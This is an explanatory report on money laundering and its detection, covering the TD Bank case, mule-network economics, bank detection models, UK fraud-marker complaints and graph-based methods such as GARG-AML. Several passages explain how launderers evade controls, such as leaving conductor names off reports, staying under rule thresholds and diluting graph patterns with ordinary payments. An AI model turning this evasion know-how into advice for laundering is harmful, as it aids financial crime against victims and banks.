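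The network used several TD branches but laundered the most at one in Midtown Manhattan, where an employee named Aquino handled more of its transactions than anyone else, according to AML Intelligence (2026). Banking Dive reports that he processed about 1,680 official bank cheques worth about $92 million, almost all with a matching cash deposit of more than $10,000.

Each of those deposits required a CTR. Aquino knew that Sze was making the deposits but never named him as the conductor on the reports, so an investigator searching CTRs for Sze's name would not have found them. Sze didn't need to keep his deposits small, because the reports left out his name, the one fact that linked them.

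This saved a great deal of work, because smurfs would have needed at least 9,200 deposits of $10,000 or less to place $92 million without a CTR. Sze paid Aquino about $11,000 in retail gift cards. Across TD Bank, Sze's network gave employees more than $57,000 in gift cards while it moved $470 million. In both cases, the gift cards came to about 12 cents for every $1,000 moved.

According to the Justice Department, Aquino knew that TD Bank had closed other accounts linked to Sze for suspicious activity, and a colleague told him that Sze's activity "looks like money laundering". In February 2021 he still helped Sze put almost $2 million in cash through a third party's account, in three transactions. Aquino has since pleaded guilty.

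Besides having staff who took bribes, TD Bank didn't automatically monitor 92% of its transaction volume, about $18.3 trillion, from January 2018 to April 2024, and it had hardly changed its monitoring system in nearly a decade, according to Morristown Minute's *TD Bank Faces $1.8 Billion in Penalties*. Employees described the bank as "convenient" for criminals. Three laundering networks, including Sze's, moved more than $670 million through it. The bank also let more than $5 billion pass through accounts it had already decided to close.

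TD Bank pleaded guilty in 2024. Courthouse News reported penalties of $1.3 billion to FinCEN and $1.8 billion to the Justice Department, together more than four times the amount the three networks moved.

Another TD employee charged even less for his help. Prosecutors say that Leonardo Ayala, a teller in Florida, used a drive-through window to issue dozens of cards for out-of-state accounts while the customers were absent. He took $50 bribes, according to American Banker's *How a TD Bank teller laundered millions for $50 bribes*.

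Sze's case gives a reason for banks to keep adding up deposits by conductor, although two banks suggested to the GAO that this should stop. Sze used many account holders, so totals by conductor would have combined money that totals by account holder would have split up, provided that staff named him as the conductor.

### What do the fees show?

An indictment quoted by the law firm Paul, Weiss alleges that Chinese-run exchange businesses in the United States charge 0.5% to 2% of the money they move, while traditional launderers typically charged 5% to 10% or more. On $1 million of drug cash, a trafficker would pay $5,000 to $20,000 instead of $50,000 to $100,000 or more. The case was still open when Paul, Weiss wrote about it, and the two ranges may not cover quite the same service.

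A 1% fee looks too small to pay for mules. The student in the earlier example kept $2,000 of a $40,000 payment, or 5%. A network that charged traffickers 1% and paid its mules 5% would lose $40,000 on every $1 million it laundered.

Mules who deposit cash may accept much less than 5%. The networks also earn money from the people in China who buy the dollars. If those buyers paid, for illustration, 5% more than the official exchange rate, the network would earn $50,000 from them on each $1 million and would need only a small fee from the trafficker. It might even charge him no fee, since it sells the dollars he supplies.

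Someone else may be paying most of the cost of laundering, so the low fee doesn't prove that laundering has become cheap to carry out or that banks' controls have stopped mattering. Either way, the trafficker pays little. Cost was probably a weak deterrent even when he paid 10%, since he still kept 90% of his money. At 1%, a new control that doubled the fee would cost him another $10,000 per million, which seems unlikely to deter anyone from selling drugs.

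Controls on cash deposits can still reduce a network's capacity. The price it charges traffickers may depend as much on Chinese policy as on American banks. If China raised its $50,000 limit, fewer people would need the network's dollars, and the network would probably have to raise that price.

### What stops a network from growing?

The number of mules in the earlier formula was simply a figure that the controller chose. In practice he has to keep replacing them. Suppose a network wants to move V dollars a day, each account can carry v dollars a day without attracting attention, and a bank closes each account after d days on average. The network needs V ÷ v accounts open at any time, and its recruiters have to find

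V ÷ (v × d)

new ones every day. To move $1 million a day at $10,000 an account, a network needs 100 accounts. If an account lasts 50 days, recruiters must find two new ones a day. If banks cut that to ten days, they must find ten. The numbers are invented, but they show why closing accounts sooner can limit a network even if the police arrest nobody.

Closing accounts has much less effect when the same people can use others. TD Bank closed accounts linked to Sze, but he kept using accounts in other names. A student with accounts at five banks can lose one and continue with four. Account life in the formula should therefore be the time until a network loses a usable person, which may be much longer than the life of one account.

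Recruiting faster raises the risk of being reported. A controller who has run out of acquaintances has to approach strangers, and a job advertisement that reaches thousands of them will also reach people who recognise it as mule recruitment and report it.

Theft by mules also limits a network's size, although nobody knows by how much. The money sits in an account in the mule's name, and if she keeps it, the controller can't sue her and won't go to the police, so these thefts leave few records. He can give her less time to take the money by moving it on quickly. More than half of the money that enters British mule accounts leaves within an hour, according to Payments Industry Intelligence's summary of an analysis by RUSI, a London think tank. Speed also helps the controller get the money out before a bank can freeze it, so fast transfers alone aren't evidence of theft. The Spanish group protected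 itself differently, by using the accounts itself after the women had gone home.

In the European operations, police made between 9 and 28 arrests for every 100 mules they identified, and some of those arrested may have been recruiters. The average mule's risk of arrest is even lower, because many mules are never identified.

The controller can lose more than one account if an arrested mule talks. Suppose each mule who knows him has a 2% chance of becoming an informant, independently of the others. The chance that at least one informs is 18% with ten such mules and 87% with 100. A controller who wants to expand his network therefore has good reason to deal with mules through recruiters and messaging apps, as the Latvian courier's employer apparently did. The recruiters are then the people who can identify him, so arresting them is more useful than arresting the mules.

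A bribed bank employee gets around several of these limits. Aquino handled $92 million, far more than an ordinary mule could, and was paid very little for it. But Sze depended heavily on him and his colleagues, and an employee who signs the paperwork leaves a clear trail.

### Do launderers switch when one method closes?

The cases contain some evidence that launderers change their methods when banks block them. The group in Spain first opened accounts with Spanish citizens' personal data and later recruited Ukrainian women. Sze moved cash through a third party's account after TD Bank had closed accounts linked to him. Neither case shows what caused the change. The Spanish group may have found that real customers with real documents worked better, even if banks were still accepting the stolen identities.

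The pandemic closures of 2020 offer a way to test the idea. A restaurant can hide drug money by depositing it with its takings, but a closed restaurant has no takings to explain the deposits. If launderers who lost this cover turned to structuring, SARs about structuring should have risen most in places that had many cash businesses and closed them.

A rise alone would be weak evidence because it could have other causes. Shopkeepers whose trade had collapsed would have made smaller and less regular deposits, which can look like structuring. Households changed how they used cash, and banks' monitoring could have flagged lawful customers whose behavior was merely unusual. Drug sales may also have changed, which would have changed the amount of cash that needed laundering.

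A researcher could compare counties with many and few cash businesses, before and after the closures, to remove changes that affected the whole country equally. Shopkeepers would still affect the comparison, because they are most numerous in the counties where switching should be strongest. The researcher could therefore leave out reports about the closed businesses and their owners, then check whether structuring by other people rose and fell back when the businesses reopened. Even that pattern would show only a change in what banks reported. Investigators would need to follow particular people from one method to the other to establish that the same launderers had switched.

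## How does a bank recognise a mule account?

Closing mule accounts sooner forces a network to recruit faster, but the bank has to find the accounts first. The bank can see from its own records who opened an account, what money has gone in and out, and which phone or computer the customer uses. It usually can't tell why a stranger sent the money or what happens to it at the next bank, so it looks for features more common in mule accounts than in ordinary ones.

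A feature helps a bank recognise mule accounts to the extent that mules and other customers differ on it. If 40% of mules and 2% of other customers send most of a deposit elsewhere on the same day (invented figures), a mule is 20 times as likely to do it. If the rate were 40% in both groups, this behaviour would not help the bank distinguish them.

### Checks when the account opens

A controller who can't recruit enough people may try to open accounts under false identities. FinCEN (2024) reported that criminals had used generative AI to alter or invent driving licences and passports. Some had opened accounts with these documents and used them to launder the proceeds of cheque, loan and unemployment fraud. Others used such accounts as funnel accounts, where people in several places pay in cash and another member of the group withdraws it elsewhere.

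A forged passport may look perfect but conflict with other evidence. The face may look much younger than the date of birth implies, or two documents may disagree. A reverse image search may find the same face in an online gallery of AI-generated portraits. Banks often discover such forgeries only when they recheck the documents used to open the account, after something else about it has looked suspicious.

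Banks can also ask for a live video check. FinCEN advises them to be wary of an applicant who reports repeated technical faults or asks to switch to another means of communication. An honest applicant with an old laptop may have the same faults, and FinCEN warns that no single sign is proof. Some checking software can detect a webcam plug-in that plays recorded video instead of live video.

Document checks don't identify a mule who applies with her own passport, such as the student who "processed payments". The bank can check whether another bank has already caught her. Most British firms consult the National Fraud Database when someone applies for an account, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *FCA publishes key findings from multi-firm review on the proceeds of fraud* (2023). Some also use facial recognition, device profiling and location data, but the regulator found that others made much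 less effort.

A shared database lists only the people banks report to it. The FCA's *Firms' use of the National Fraud Database (NFD)* found that 25 firms removed 194,084 money mules between January 2022 and September 2023 but reported only 37% of them to the database. The other 122,000 or so could apply to another bank without their removal appearing there. Some firms may not have reported mules because the database requires stronger evidence than they needed to close an account.

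### What the account does afterwards

A customer barely touches her account for two years, then receives large payments from five strangers in a week. She may have started a business or lent the account to someone. Dormant accounts appeal to controllers because the identity checks were done long ago and an old account looks more respectable than a new one. FinCEN's alert lists rapid transactions through accounts that are new or have little history as a warning sign. NewsX's *Why Do MHA, RBI Harness AI To Detect, Shut Down Mule Accounts?* adds sudden jumps in volume, payments from many unrelated senders and repeated withdrawals in different places.

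Money also tends to leave a mule account quickly, because the controller wants to move it before the victim complains. Many honest people empty their accounts quickly too, for example by paying rent on payday. FinCEN uses a narrower signal that excludes most rent payments: the customer withdraws the money immediately and in a way that is hard to reverse, such as a transfer abroad or to an offshore cryptocurrency exchange.

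A bank can compare an account's payments with the customer's job and income, as banks did with many of the Chinese networks' large cash deposits. This works less well for a mule who handles a few hundred pounds at a time. The bank's information may also be out of date. For example, a customer who wrote "student" on a form six years ago may now be a dentist.

A bank can also look for devices and contact details shared between accounts. If one phone logs in to the accounts of twelve apparently unconnected customers, one person may be running them all. Couples and carers also share phones, but seldom to use twelve accounts. FinCEN's list includes logins from an IP address (the number that identifies an internet connection) that doesn't fit the customer, and apparently coordinated activity among similar accounts. Shared devices are most useful as a signal when the controller operates the accounts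 himself, as the group in Spain did, because a mule who follows instructions on her own phone at home won't trigger it.

### How do banks combine the signals?

Suppose an account has been almost unused for two years. One morning it receives £6,000 from three strangers, and by the afternoon £5,700 has gone to a cryptocurrency exchange.

A rule is a condition that the bank's staff write down. For example, a rule might flag any account that has been inactive for six months, receives more than £5,000 and sends out at least 80% of it within a day. It would catch this account, and an employee could explain why. But a controller who worked out the limit could send £4,900, much as a smurf deposits $9,900. If the bank lowers the limit or adds more rules, it will flag more honest customers. The Reserve Bank of India's innovation hub reviewed existing systems with banks before building its own. Vajiram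 & Ravi's *RBI Launches AI-Powered Model, MuleHunter.AI, to Combat Mule Bank Accounts* reports that rule-based systems were often slow and produced many false positives.

Developers build a supervised model from past accounts that staff have labelled as mules or as ordinary, using them to fit a formula that turns many features into one score. A payment of £4,900 then scores almost the same as one of £5,100, and a long dormant period can count for more when the money also leaves quickly. The weakness is that some of the labels are wrong. Mules whom nobody caught are labelled as ordinary, and innocent people whose accounts the bank closed may be labelled as mules. The model will therefore be best at finding the kinds of mule account that the bank already finds.

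An anomaly model needs no labels. It measures how far an account departs from its own past or from similar customers' accounts, so it can flag a method the bank has never seen. It would probably flag the £6,000 account, but it would also flag an inheritance or the deposit for a house. It could miss a mule who has received small, regular payments since she opened the account, because those payments are normal for her.

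Banks can combine several methods. In Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), a review commissioned by the UK's Payment Systems Regulator (PSR), one British firm said it runs 33 AI models for fraud and combines their results so that staff can pick out payments to discuss with customers.

### Why would most alerts be wrong?

Suppose a bank has 1,000,000 accounts, of which 3,000 belong to mules. Its model catches 70% of the mules and wrongly flags 1% of the other accounts, so it flags 2,100 mule accounts and 9,970 legitimate ones. These numbers are invented, but any such system has this problem, because mules are rare and even a low error rate across all the other accounts produces many false alarms.

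| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mules | 2,100 | 900 | 3,000 |
| Other customers | 9,970 | 987,030 | 997,000 |
| Total | 12,070 | 987,930 | 1,000,000 |

Only 2,100 of the 12,070 alerts, or about 17%, are correct. Mules are 70 times as likely to be flagged as other customers, but other customers outnumber them 332 to 1, so most alerts are still wrong. For half its alerts to be correct while it catches the same mules, the bank would have to flag no more than about 0.2% of other customers.

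A second check can remove many of the false alerts. Suppose the bank looks at device records for the 12,070 flagged accounts and finds something wrong with 60% of the mules and 6% of the others. That leaves 1,260 mules and about 598 innocent customers, so 68% of the accounts still flagged are mules. But the bank has also dropped 840 mules it had already flagged. The second check must also add information that the first model lacked. If both relied heavily on how fast money left the account, the same innocent people would tend to fail both.

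If the bank froze every account after the first alert, it would lock almost 10,000 innocent people out of their money to stop 2,100 mules. Reviewing each alert for 15 minutes instead would take about 3,000 hours. A bank with a million customers could manage that, but most of the money leaves within an hour, so a review the next morning will often come too late.

A bank can avoid part of this dilemma by delaying one payment while leaving the rest of the account open. An innocent customer then waits a few hours for a transfer but can still buy food. The bank can reserve a full freeze for accounts with several independent warning signs or a fraud report from a victim.

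### MuleHunter.AI

MuleHunter.AI is the best-known system built specifically to find mule accounts. The innovation hub of India's central bank, the Reserve Bank of India (RBI), developed it in 2024 after analysing 19 patterns of behaviour in such accounts. CDO Magazine describes it as a machine-learning system that analyses transactions, and says several banks helped develop the patterns. Rajesh George (2026), in the Malayalam newspaper *Mathrubhumi*, reports that it also tracks IP addresses, devices and fake identity documents, and sends alerts in real time.

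More than 26 banks were using it by May 2026, according to Business Today's *Indian govt, RBI's innovation hub signs AI pact to tackle financial frauds* (2026). That month the hub agreed to add data from the government cybercrime centre's register of suspects.

The published results give little detail. Outlook Business' *RBI Introduces AI to Curb Financial Frauds* described a pilot at two large state-owned banks only as promising. Moneycontrol's *RBI's fraud detection tool MuleHunter.AI expands reach* (2025) quotes an RBI official who said that Canara Bank had reached 95% accuracy in detecting mule accounts. The RBI's own subsidiary built the tool, and the report does not compare it with the bank's previous system or give a false positive rate.

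Without those figures, it is unclear what the 95% means. In the invented example, the model classifies 98.9% of accounts correctly, but 83% of its alerts are wrong. A model that flagged nobody would classify 99.7% of accounts correctly and catch no mules. If Canara's 95% is the share of all accounts classified correctly, and mules are as rare as in the example, the model makes 50,000 errors per million accounts, and at most 6% of its alerts are right. The official may instead have meant that 95% of the flagged accounts were mules, which would be an excellent result, or that the model found 95% of known mules.

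The RBI's governor, Sanjay Malhotra, has also said that 20,000 mule accounts are detected each month, according to EaseMoney's *RBI AI MuleHunter detecting mule accounts*. He may have been counting accounts that banks had investigated and confirmed as mules, or he may have been counting alerts. If they were alerts, and were right as often as those in the example, only about 3,500 of the 20,000 accounts would be mules.

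Outsiders can't easily find out which he meant. Mahitiadhikar (2025), an Indian blog, carries a report that the RBI refused a freedom-of-information request for the number of accounts that MuleHunter.AI had identified or that banks had acted on. The RBI said it held the information in confidence for the banks and that publishing it could harm their competitive interests. The concern about competition seems weak for the most important figure, the count of confirmed and mistaken alerts across all banks, because that total would reveal little about any one bank.

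India is also planning a graded response to risky payments, which the head of the company that will run the system described in Rediff's *RBI Targets Mule Accounts With AI* (2026). Payers and recipients will each get a low, medium or high risk score. A bank can let a low-risk payment through at once, delay a medium-risk one and check a high-risk one further, including by asking the recipient for documents. Each bank will decide how much risk it accepts. A graded response suits a system with many false positives better than automatic freezing would, provided banks respond quickly when a customer sends the documents.

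### What happens to people whom banks wrongly suspect?

In Britain, a bank that decides a customer is a mule can close the account and add a marker against the customer's name, which other banks can see, to the National Fraud Database run by Cifas. Cifas's rules require reasonable grounds to believe that someone has committed or attempted a fraud or financial crime, and the evidence must be "clear, relevant and rigorous". If the customer complains, the Financial Ombudsman Service also considers whether the customer knew about the fraud. In decision *DRN-5813514*, the ombudsman said he would order Monzo, an app-based bank, to remove the marker if the customer had received the money unwittingly.

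Monzo placed a marker against a woman identified as Ms A after another bank reported that payments of £1,825 into her account were fraudulent. When Monzo asked about the payments, it received a reply that the money was a gift from a friend, along with requests to change her PIN and switch off facial recognition. Ms A then told Monzo that she had lost her phone. Monzo didn't believe her, and she discovered the marker only after her other accounts were closed.

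According to the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-5971166* (2026), Monzo later noticed that someone had used the device from another country during the attempts to change those settings. Banks normally use device records to find mules, but this one was evidence that the customer wasn't a mule. Monzo accepted that it should have paid more attention to her message, and that it would not have marked her if it had. The marker had stayed in place for seven months. Monzo first offered £250, and the ombudsman awarded £500.

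In the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-5972798*, HSBC defended a marker it had placed against a customer called Mr T. He had received £13,156 in January 2024, which HSBC later heard was the proceeds of fraud. He said a buyer had paid him for commercial equipment, and he produced an invoice. HSBC replied that he had ignored its attempts to contact him, and that his statements and the existence of a fraud report were enough evidence. But it couldn't produce the report, and the ombudsman ordered it to remove the marker and pay him £200. She also criticised Mr T for taking months to complain and producing the invoice late. Her decision establishes that HSBC lacked proof, but leaves open whether the sale was real.

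A marker can affect more than current accounts. Rippengale (2025), in *DRN-5946650*, told Santander to remove one that had made it harder for a customer to remortgage. Even a justified marker can have severe effects. Quinn (2026), in *DRN-6083909*, found that a Monzo customer had known he was receiving fraudulent money and let the marker stand. The customer had no access to a bank account, and his employer was paying him in cash.

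These cases can't show how often banks make mistakes, because only people who discover a marker and pursue a complaint reach the ombudsman. *What is Fraudscape 2026, what does it tell us about increasing fraud*, by the law firm Gherson, gives more than 206,000 cases of "misuse of facility" in 2025, up 43% in a year. HSBC used this category for Mr T, but it covers other misconduct as well as muling. If banks were wrong in 1% of those cases, they would have marked about 2,000 people unfairly that year. Gherson says more people are asking it for help with wrongful markers, but it also earns fees from them.

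### What changes when the receiving bank has to pay?

In an authorised push payment (APP) scam, a fraudster tricks the victim into sending the money. Under Britain's earlier voluntary code, the victim's bank often reimbursed the victim, while the bank that held the mule's account generally paid nothing. Since October 2024, the victim's bank has had to reimburse eligible consumers up to £85,000 per claim, normally within five business days, and the mule's bank must pay half.

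Suppose each mule in the invented example would receive £4,000 from fraud that must be reimbursed. The receiving bank's half is £2,000. If 17% of alerts are right and a review always stops the money in time, each review saves the bank £340 on average, so a review that costs £50 is well worth making. Before the change, the bank would have paid for the review, but the saving would have gone to the victim or the victim's bank.

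Victims got back £316 million in the scheme's first 18 months, or 88% of their losses from the scams it covered, according to PSR (2026). If receiving banks bore half of every refund, they paid £158 million.

Interviews in Frontier Economics' technical report suggest that banks responded to the rule. One large bank had already been reimbursing its own customers and said the rule hardly altered its plans for outgoing payments. For incoming payments, however, the equal split of reimbursements gave its fraud staff "more ammunition" when they asked for funding, and the bank introduced a new detection system. A firm outside the old code feared that its losses could rise to £15 million or £20 million a year. Its chief executive led a review that produced new models and rules, closer monitoring of incoming money and a way to hold suspicious payments. Its losses were about 50% below its own forecast,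 which may have been too pessimistic.

Frontier also measured how much scam money each firm received relative to all its incoming payments. The five firms with the highest rates before the policy cut them by between 52% and 94%. Among the five with the lowest rates, the largest cut was 23%, and some made no cut. Frontier calculated these rates from the sending banks' records, so they didn't rely on the receiving banks' own reports.

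This pattern would be expected if the new liability had worked, because the worst firms had the most to lose. But firms with weak controls had the easiest improvements to make, and some might have caught up anyway. Unusually high rates also tend to fall back by chance.

Frontier Economics estimates that the value of APP scams across the market was about 21% lower in the policy's first year than in 2023, a fall equivalent to £73 million a year. The PSR attributes the fall to its policy. Frontier says only that the policy caused it "at least partially", because the rule applied to every firm at once and there was no unaffected group to compare. The estimate includes only scams that victims reported within six months, which leaves out many investment scams. UK Finance, the banks' trade association, recorded a rise in claims in 2025, but it counts a scam when the bank closes the claim, so its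 figures include many older frauds.

Some fraud may have moved to international payments, which the rule doesn't cover. Consumers' losses to scams that sent money abroad rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025. Frontier estimates the extra cost to firms at £44 million to £56 million a year, which leaves a net benefit of £17 million to £29 million. If the policy caused the whole increase in international scams, and scams not yet reported fell as much as the others, the net result would be between a loss of £4 million and a gain of £8 million. Frontier still thinks the policy was probably worthwhile, because fraud would otherwise have grown.

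Mules can also move between banks. One smaller firm told Frontier that it blocks suspected fraudsters, but they return through "another account and another account". Little of the money comes back once it has left the first mule's account. Victims' banks recovered 16% of the value of reimbursable claims.

The rule also increases what a bank pays for missing a mule, but not what it pays for accusing an innocent customer. The receiving bank's half of a maximum claim is £42,500, while the ombudsman awarded Mr T £200 and Ms A £500. Frontier found little evidence of serious harm to consumers in general, and said the extra friction fell mainly on riskier payments and customers, including suspected mules, a group that included Ms A. A bank that considered only these costs would accept many more false positives than its customers would, especially among people whose accounts earn it little.

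## How does network analysis find money that is split and recombined?

A bank that scores accounts one at a time can miss a mule whose account looks ordinary. An analyst who also traces where the mule's money came from and where it went may find several other customers whose money took the same route.

### Shapes in a transaction graph

A transaction graph is a network in which accounts are points and payments are arrows between them. Researchers look for a few shapes in it. In a fan-out, one account pays many others, and in a fan-in, many accounts pay one. In a scatter-gather, one account pays many intermediaries, which then pay one destination. In a gather-scatter, many accounts pay a single account, which then pays many others.

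Suppose a fraudster's account sends $9,500 to each of four students, and each student sends $9,000 to the same account abroad. Any one of these payments could be innocent, since a student might receive $9,500 as a loan and spend $9,000 on tuition. It is much harder to explain why four people with no other connection all received money from one account and sent it to another. Making the payments smaller wouldn't hide this pattern, because it doesn't depend on the amounts.

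*AutoAudit* (Lee, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) lists three properties that make a group of intermediaries suspicious: there are many of them, they rarely pay one another, and they rarely deal with anyone outside the scheme. The second property helps separate mules from, say, four flatmates who work for the same employer and pay the same landlord, because flatmates also pay one another back for food and bills. Mules have a reason to avoid paying one another, because such payments would help an investigator who caught one mule find the rest.

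In the $900,000 example, the controller could deposit more cash under the $10,000 limit with every smurf he recruited. But each added intermediary also enlarges the pattern that network analysis looks for in the transaction graph.

But the graph contains only payments between accounts. Those smurfs deposited cash, which has no sending account, so an analyst would find nothing in the graph until the smurfs sent the money on. If they all sent it to one account, the payments would form a fan-in.

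### GARG-AML on a graph of six accounts

*GARG-AML against Smurfing* (Deprez, Baesens and colleagues, 2025) uses the idea to give each account a score from −1 to 1. A high score means that the payments around the account resemble smurfing.

The method first collects the account's second-order neighbourhood, meaning its direct counterparties and their counterparties. The simpler of the method's two versions ignores the direction of payments.

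It then writes the connections as an adjacency matrix, a grid with a row and a column for every account and a 1 wherever two accounts have dealt with each other. The order matters. The scored account comes first, then the accounts two steps away, then the direct counterparties. For a source S that pays four intermediaries, M1 to M4, who all pay a destination D, the grid is:

| | S | D | M1 | M2 | M3 | M4 |
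|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **S** | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **D** | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **M1** | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **M2** | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **M3** | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **M4** | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The ordering divides the grid into four blocks. The upper-left block covers dealings between S and D, and the lower-right block covers the intermediaries' dealings with one another. The upper-right block covers dealings between S or D and the intermediaries, and the lower-left block repeats it. In a pure scatter-gather, the upper-right and lower-left blocks contain only ones, and the upper-left and lower-right blocks contain only zeros.

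Next, the method calculates each block's density, the share of its entries that are 1. It leaves out entries that could only have one value. S must have dealt with its direct counterparties, for example, and can't have dealt directly with an account that is two steps away. If S has n direct counterparties and there are m − 1 accounts two steps away, the numbers of free entries are:

- upper-left: m² − 3m + 2
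- upper-right: mn − n
- lower-right: n² − n

Here n is 4 and m is 2, so the upper-left block has 0 free entries, the upper-right has 4 and the lower-right has 12. The score is the density of the upper-right block minus the average density of the other two, weighted by their number of free entries. The upper-left block therefore has zero weight. The free entries are all ones in the upper-right block and all zeros in the lower-right block, so the score is 1 − 0 = 1.

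Now suppose that M1 also pays rent to a landlord. The landlord is a second account two steps from S, so m rises to 3 and the upper-right block has eight free entries. Four of them are ones because D dealt with every intermediary, and a fifth is a one because the landlord dealt with M1. The density falls to 5/8, and so does the score. The same calculation gives the other rows of this table:

| Payments in the graph | Upper-right density | Lower-right density | Score of S |
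|---|---|---|---|
| Pure scatter-gather | 4/4 | 0/12 | 1.00 |
| M1 and M2 also deal with each other | 4/4 | 2/12 | 0.83 |
| M1 also pays a landlord | 5/8 | 0/12 | 0.63 |
| Each intermediary pays a different landlord | 8/20 | 0/12 | 0.40 |
| S also pays a shop with 20 other customers | 24/105 | 0/20 | 0.23 |

A few ordinary payments are enough to hide much of the pattern. A score of 0.40 may still stand out, since an ordinary account in Deprez and colleagues' worked example scores −0.06. But a single payment to a shop hides more of the pattern than four separate rent payments, because it links the account to all the shop's other customers.

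To limit this, they first divide the network into communities, groups of accounts that deal mostly with one another, and delete the payments between communities. This also deletes some laundering transactions. On one simulated dataset it removed about a third of them, including 57% of those in gather-scatters but only 4% of those in scatter-gathers.

The second version of GARG-AML, which uses the direction of payments, usually did worse in tests than the undirected version, although direction should help because money in a smurfing scheme flows one way. It sorts the accounts into senders, intermediaries and receivers, which gives nine blocks, two of which should be full in a smurfing scheme. Most accounts in such a scheme are intermediaries, and when the method scores one, it misclassifies the other intermediaries as senders and classifies no accounts as receivers, so even a perfect pattern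 scores at most 0.18. In the undirected version, each of the four intermediaries in the example scores 1, as S does.

### What did GARG-AML find?

Deprez and colleagues first tested the method on 66 artificial networks of roughly 100 to 100,000 accounts, in which they had planted smurfing patterns with two to ten mules each. They measured how well each method ranked the accounts by AUC, which is the chance that a random guilty account ranks above a random innocent one. Guessing gives 0.5. The results depended heavily on how they had planted the patterns:

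| Planted pattern | GARG-AML score | Score with decision tree | FlowScope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate from the rest of the network | 0.875 | 0.975 | 0.584 |
| New mules between existing accounts | 0.755 | 0.936 | 0.458 |
| Existing accounts used as mules | 0.405 | 0.738 | 0.596 |

The decision tree uses the score and summaries of the neighbouring accounts' scores, and it learns from labelled examples. The labels give it an advantage over FlowScope, an older method that doesn't need them.

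The bottom row matters most for recruited mules. The student who "processed payments" had a real account with an ordinary history, and the GARG-AML score ranked accounts like hers less accurately than random guessing would. The decision tree improved the ranking, but only about a third of its alerts for such accounts were right. The method does much better on accounts that have no other activity, such as those a controller opens with forged documents.

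Averaged over the 66 networks, the results look better than these figures, with 93.5% of the tree's alerts right across all planted patterns. But in the smallest networks, 40% to 74% of all accounts belonged to a planted pattern, so even random alerts would often have been right. Deprez and colleagues accept that such averages are hard to compare, and they rely more on how the methods ranked within each network.

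They also used two datasets from a simulator that IBM researchers published in 2023. The simulator models people, companies and banks, and labels some of their payments as laundering. The smaller dataset has 515,080 accounts and 5.1 million transactions, of which 0.1% are laundering. The larger has about 2 million accounts and 176 million transactions, of which 0.06% are laundering. The simulator arranges some laundering payments in eight named shapes, including scatter-gathers, and others in no particular shape.

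Here the score alone did poorly, with an AUC of 0.61 on the smaller dataset and 0.55 on the larger when Deprez and colleagues labelled an account as laundering if more than 10% of its transactions were laundering. GraphSAGE, a type of neural network, reached about 0.97 on both when it could also use amounts and other account details. It did much worse when given only each account's number of connections, so on this data the network's shape is much less useful for detection without those details.

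GARG-AML with a decision tree beat GraphSAGE at finding scatter-gathers in the smaller dataset. Its average precision, which measures how often alerts are right as an analyst works down the ranking, was 32.4%, against 26.5% for GraphSAGE. Random ranking would have given about 0.04%, because only about 185 of the 515,080 accounts counted as guilty in this test. The boosted version of GARG-AML, which combines many small trees, fell below 1% average precision on the larger dataset.

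Deprez and colleagues therefore claim only that their method is competitive with neural networks when labels are extremely scarce. The method also provides reasons that an analyst can put in a suspicious activity report, such as that four accounts connect the same two people but never transact with one another.

### Following the flow

GARG-AML treats a $10 payment and a $10,000 payment alike. FlowScope, which Li and colleagues introduced in 2020, instead looks for groups of senders, middle accounts and receivers with a large flow of money between them. Deprez and colleagues explain that it measures how much each middle account receives and sends, because a mule should keep almost nothing. A student who receives $9,500 and sends $9,000 keeps about 5%, while a worker who receives $4,000 in wages and pays $1,200 in rent keeps 70% until she spends it elsewhere.

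FlowScope appeared to do no better than guessing on IBM's data, in a test that left little room for a better score. Deprez and colleagues limited it to three groups, each with at most ten senders, ten middle accounts and ten receivers. It could therefore flag at most 90 accounts, while about 2,300 in the smaller dataset counted as laundering accounts under the 10% definition. Even if all 90 were laundering accounts, its AUC would have been only about 0.52.

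AutoAudit, from the same year, looks for an ordering of the adjacency matrix that takes fewer bits to record. Scattered ones take many bits, but if the source, intermediaries and destination of a smurfing scheme are placed next to each other, their ones form a simple pattern that takes fewer. The method tries candidate groups, measures how many bits each one saves, and multiplies the saving by a "purity" score, which is the share of the group's payments that belong to the pattern. If four intermediaries each receive one payment from the source, send one to the destination and have no other dealings, the purity is 8/8, or 1. If each also pays a landlord, it falls to 8/12.

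Lee and colleagues tested AutoAudit on a company's ledger of 254 accounts and a Czech bank's dataset of 11,374. Neither dataset had labelled cases of real laundering, so they planted smurfing patterns with 10 to 50 intermediaries, and reported that AutoAudit detected nearly 100% of the planted smurfing. In the company's data, they also deleted the payments between those intermediaries, which gave the patterns one of the three properties that AutoAudit looks for. They added misleading patterns to make the test harder, but the result still mainly shows that AutoAudit can find the patterns its designers described. Deprez and colleagues couldn't run it on networks of 100,000 accounts because it ran out of memory.

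Both methods can connect payments that happened in the wrong order. If a student pays an account in March and receives money from the fraudster in June, her March payment can't have included his money. In 2021, Starnini and colleagues used timing to exclude such coincidences, keeping only smurfing shapes that formed within a set period. Before searching, they narrowed 18 million accounts from a private dataset to 21,000. According to Deprez and colleagues' survey of the field, the study measured only running time, which doesn't show how many of the groups were laundering money.

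### Graph neural networks

All these methods require someone to describe the suspicious shape in advance, but a graph neural network can learn it from labelled examples. The network starts with a list of numbers for each account, such as the total amounts sent and received. In each round, it combines an account's numbers with those of its neighbours, using weights it adjusts during training. After two rounds, an account's numbers also depend on accounts two steps away, as in GARG-AML.

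*Explainable and Trustworthy AI for Anti-Money Laundering* (2026) gathers published results on IBM's data. Most are given as F1 scores, which combine the share of alerts that are right with the share of laundering found and are high only when both are high. In 2023 a basic graph network scored 28.7%. Researchers raised this to 57.2%, mainly with two changes. One passes information against the direction of payments as well as along it, so that the network uses the payments an account sends as well as those it receives. The other lets the network distinguish five payments to one account from single payments to five accounts.

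MEGA-GNN, a 2024 system, scored 78.3% on a medium-sized dataset with a high rate of laundering. Amatriciana, from 2025, scored 76% on a different dataset from the same simulator. About 81% of what it flagged was laundering, and it found about 72% of the laundering in the data. Because the datasets differ, these scores don't establish which system is better. SALT-GNN, from 2026, addresses the failure of one standard type of graph network on accounts with very many connections, where it scored below 1%.

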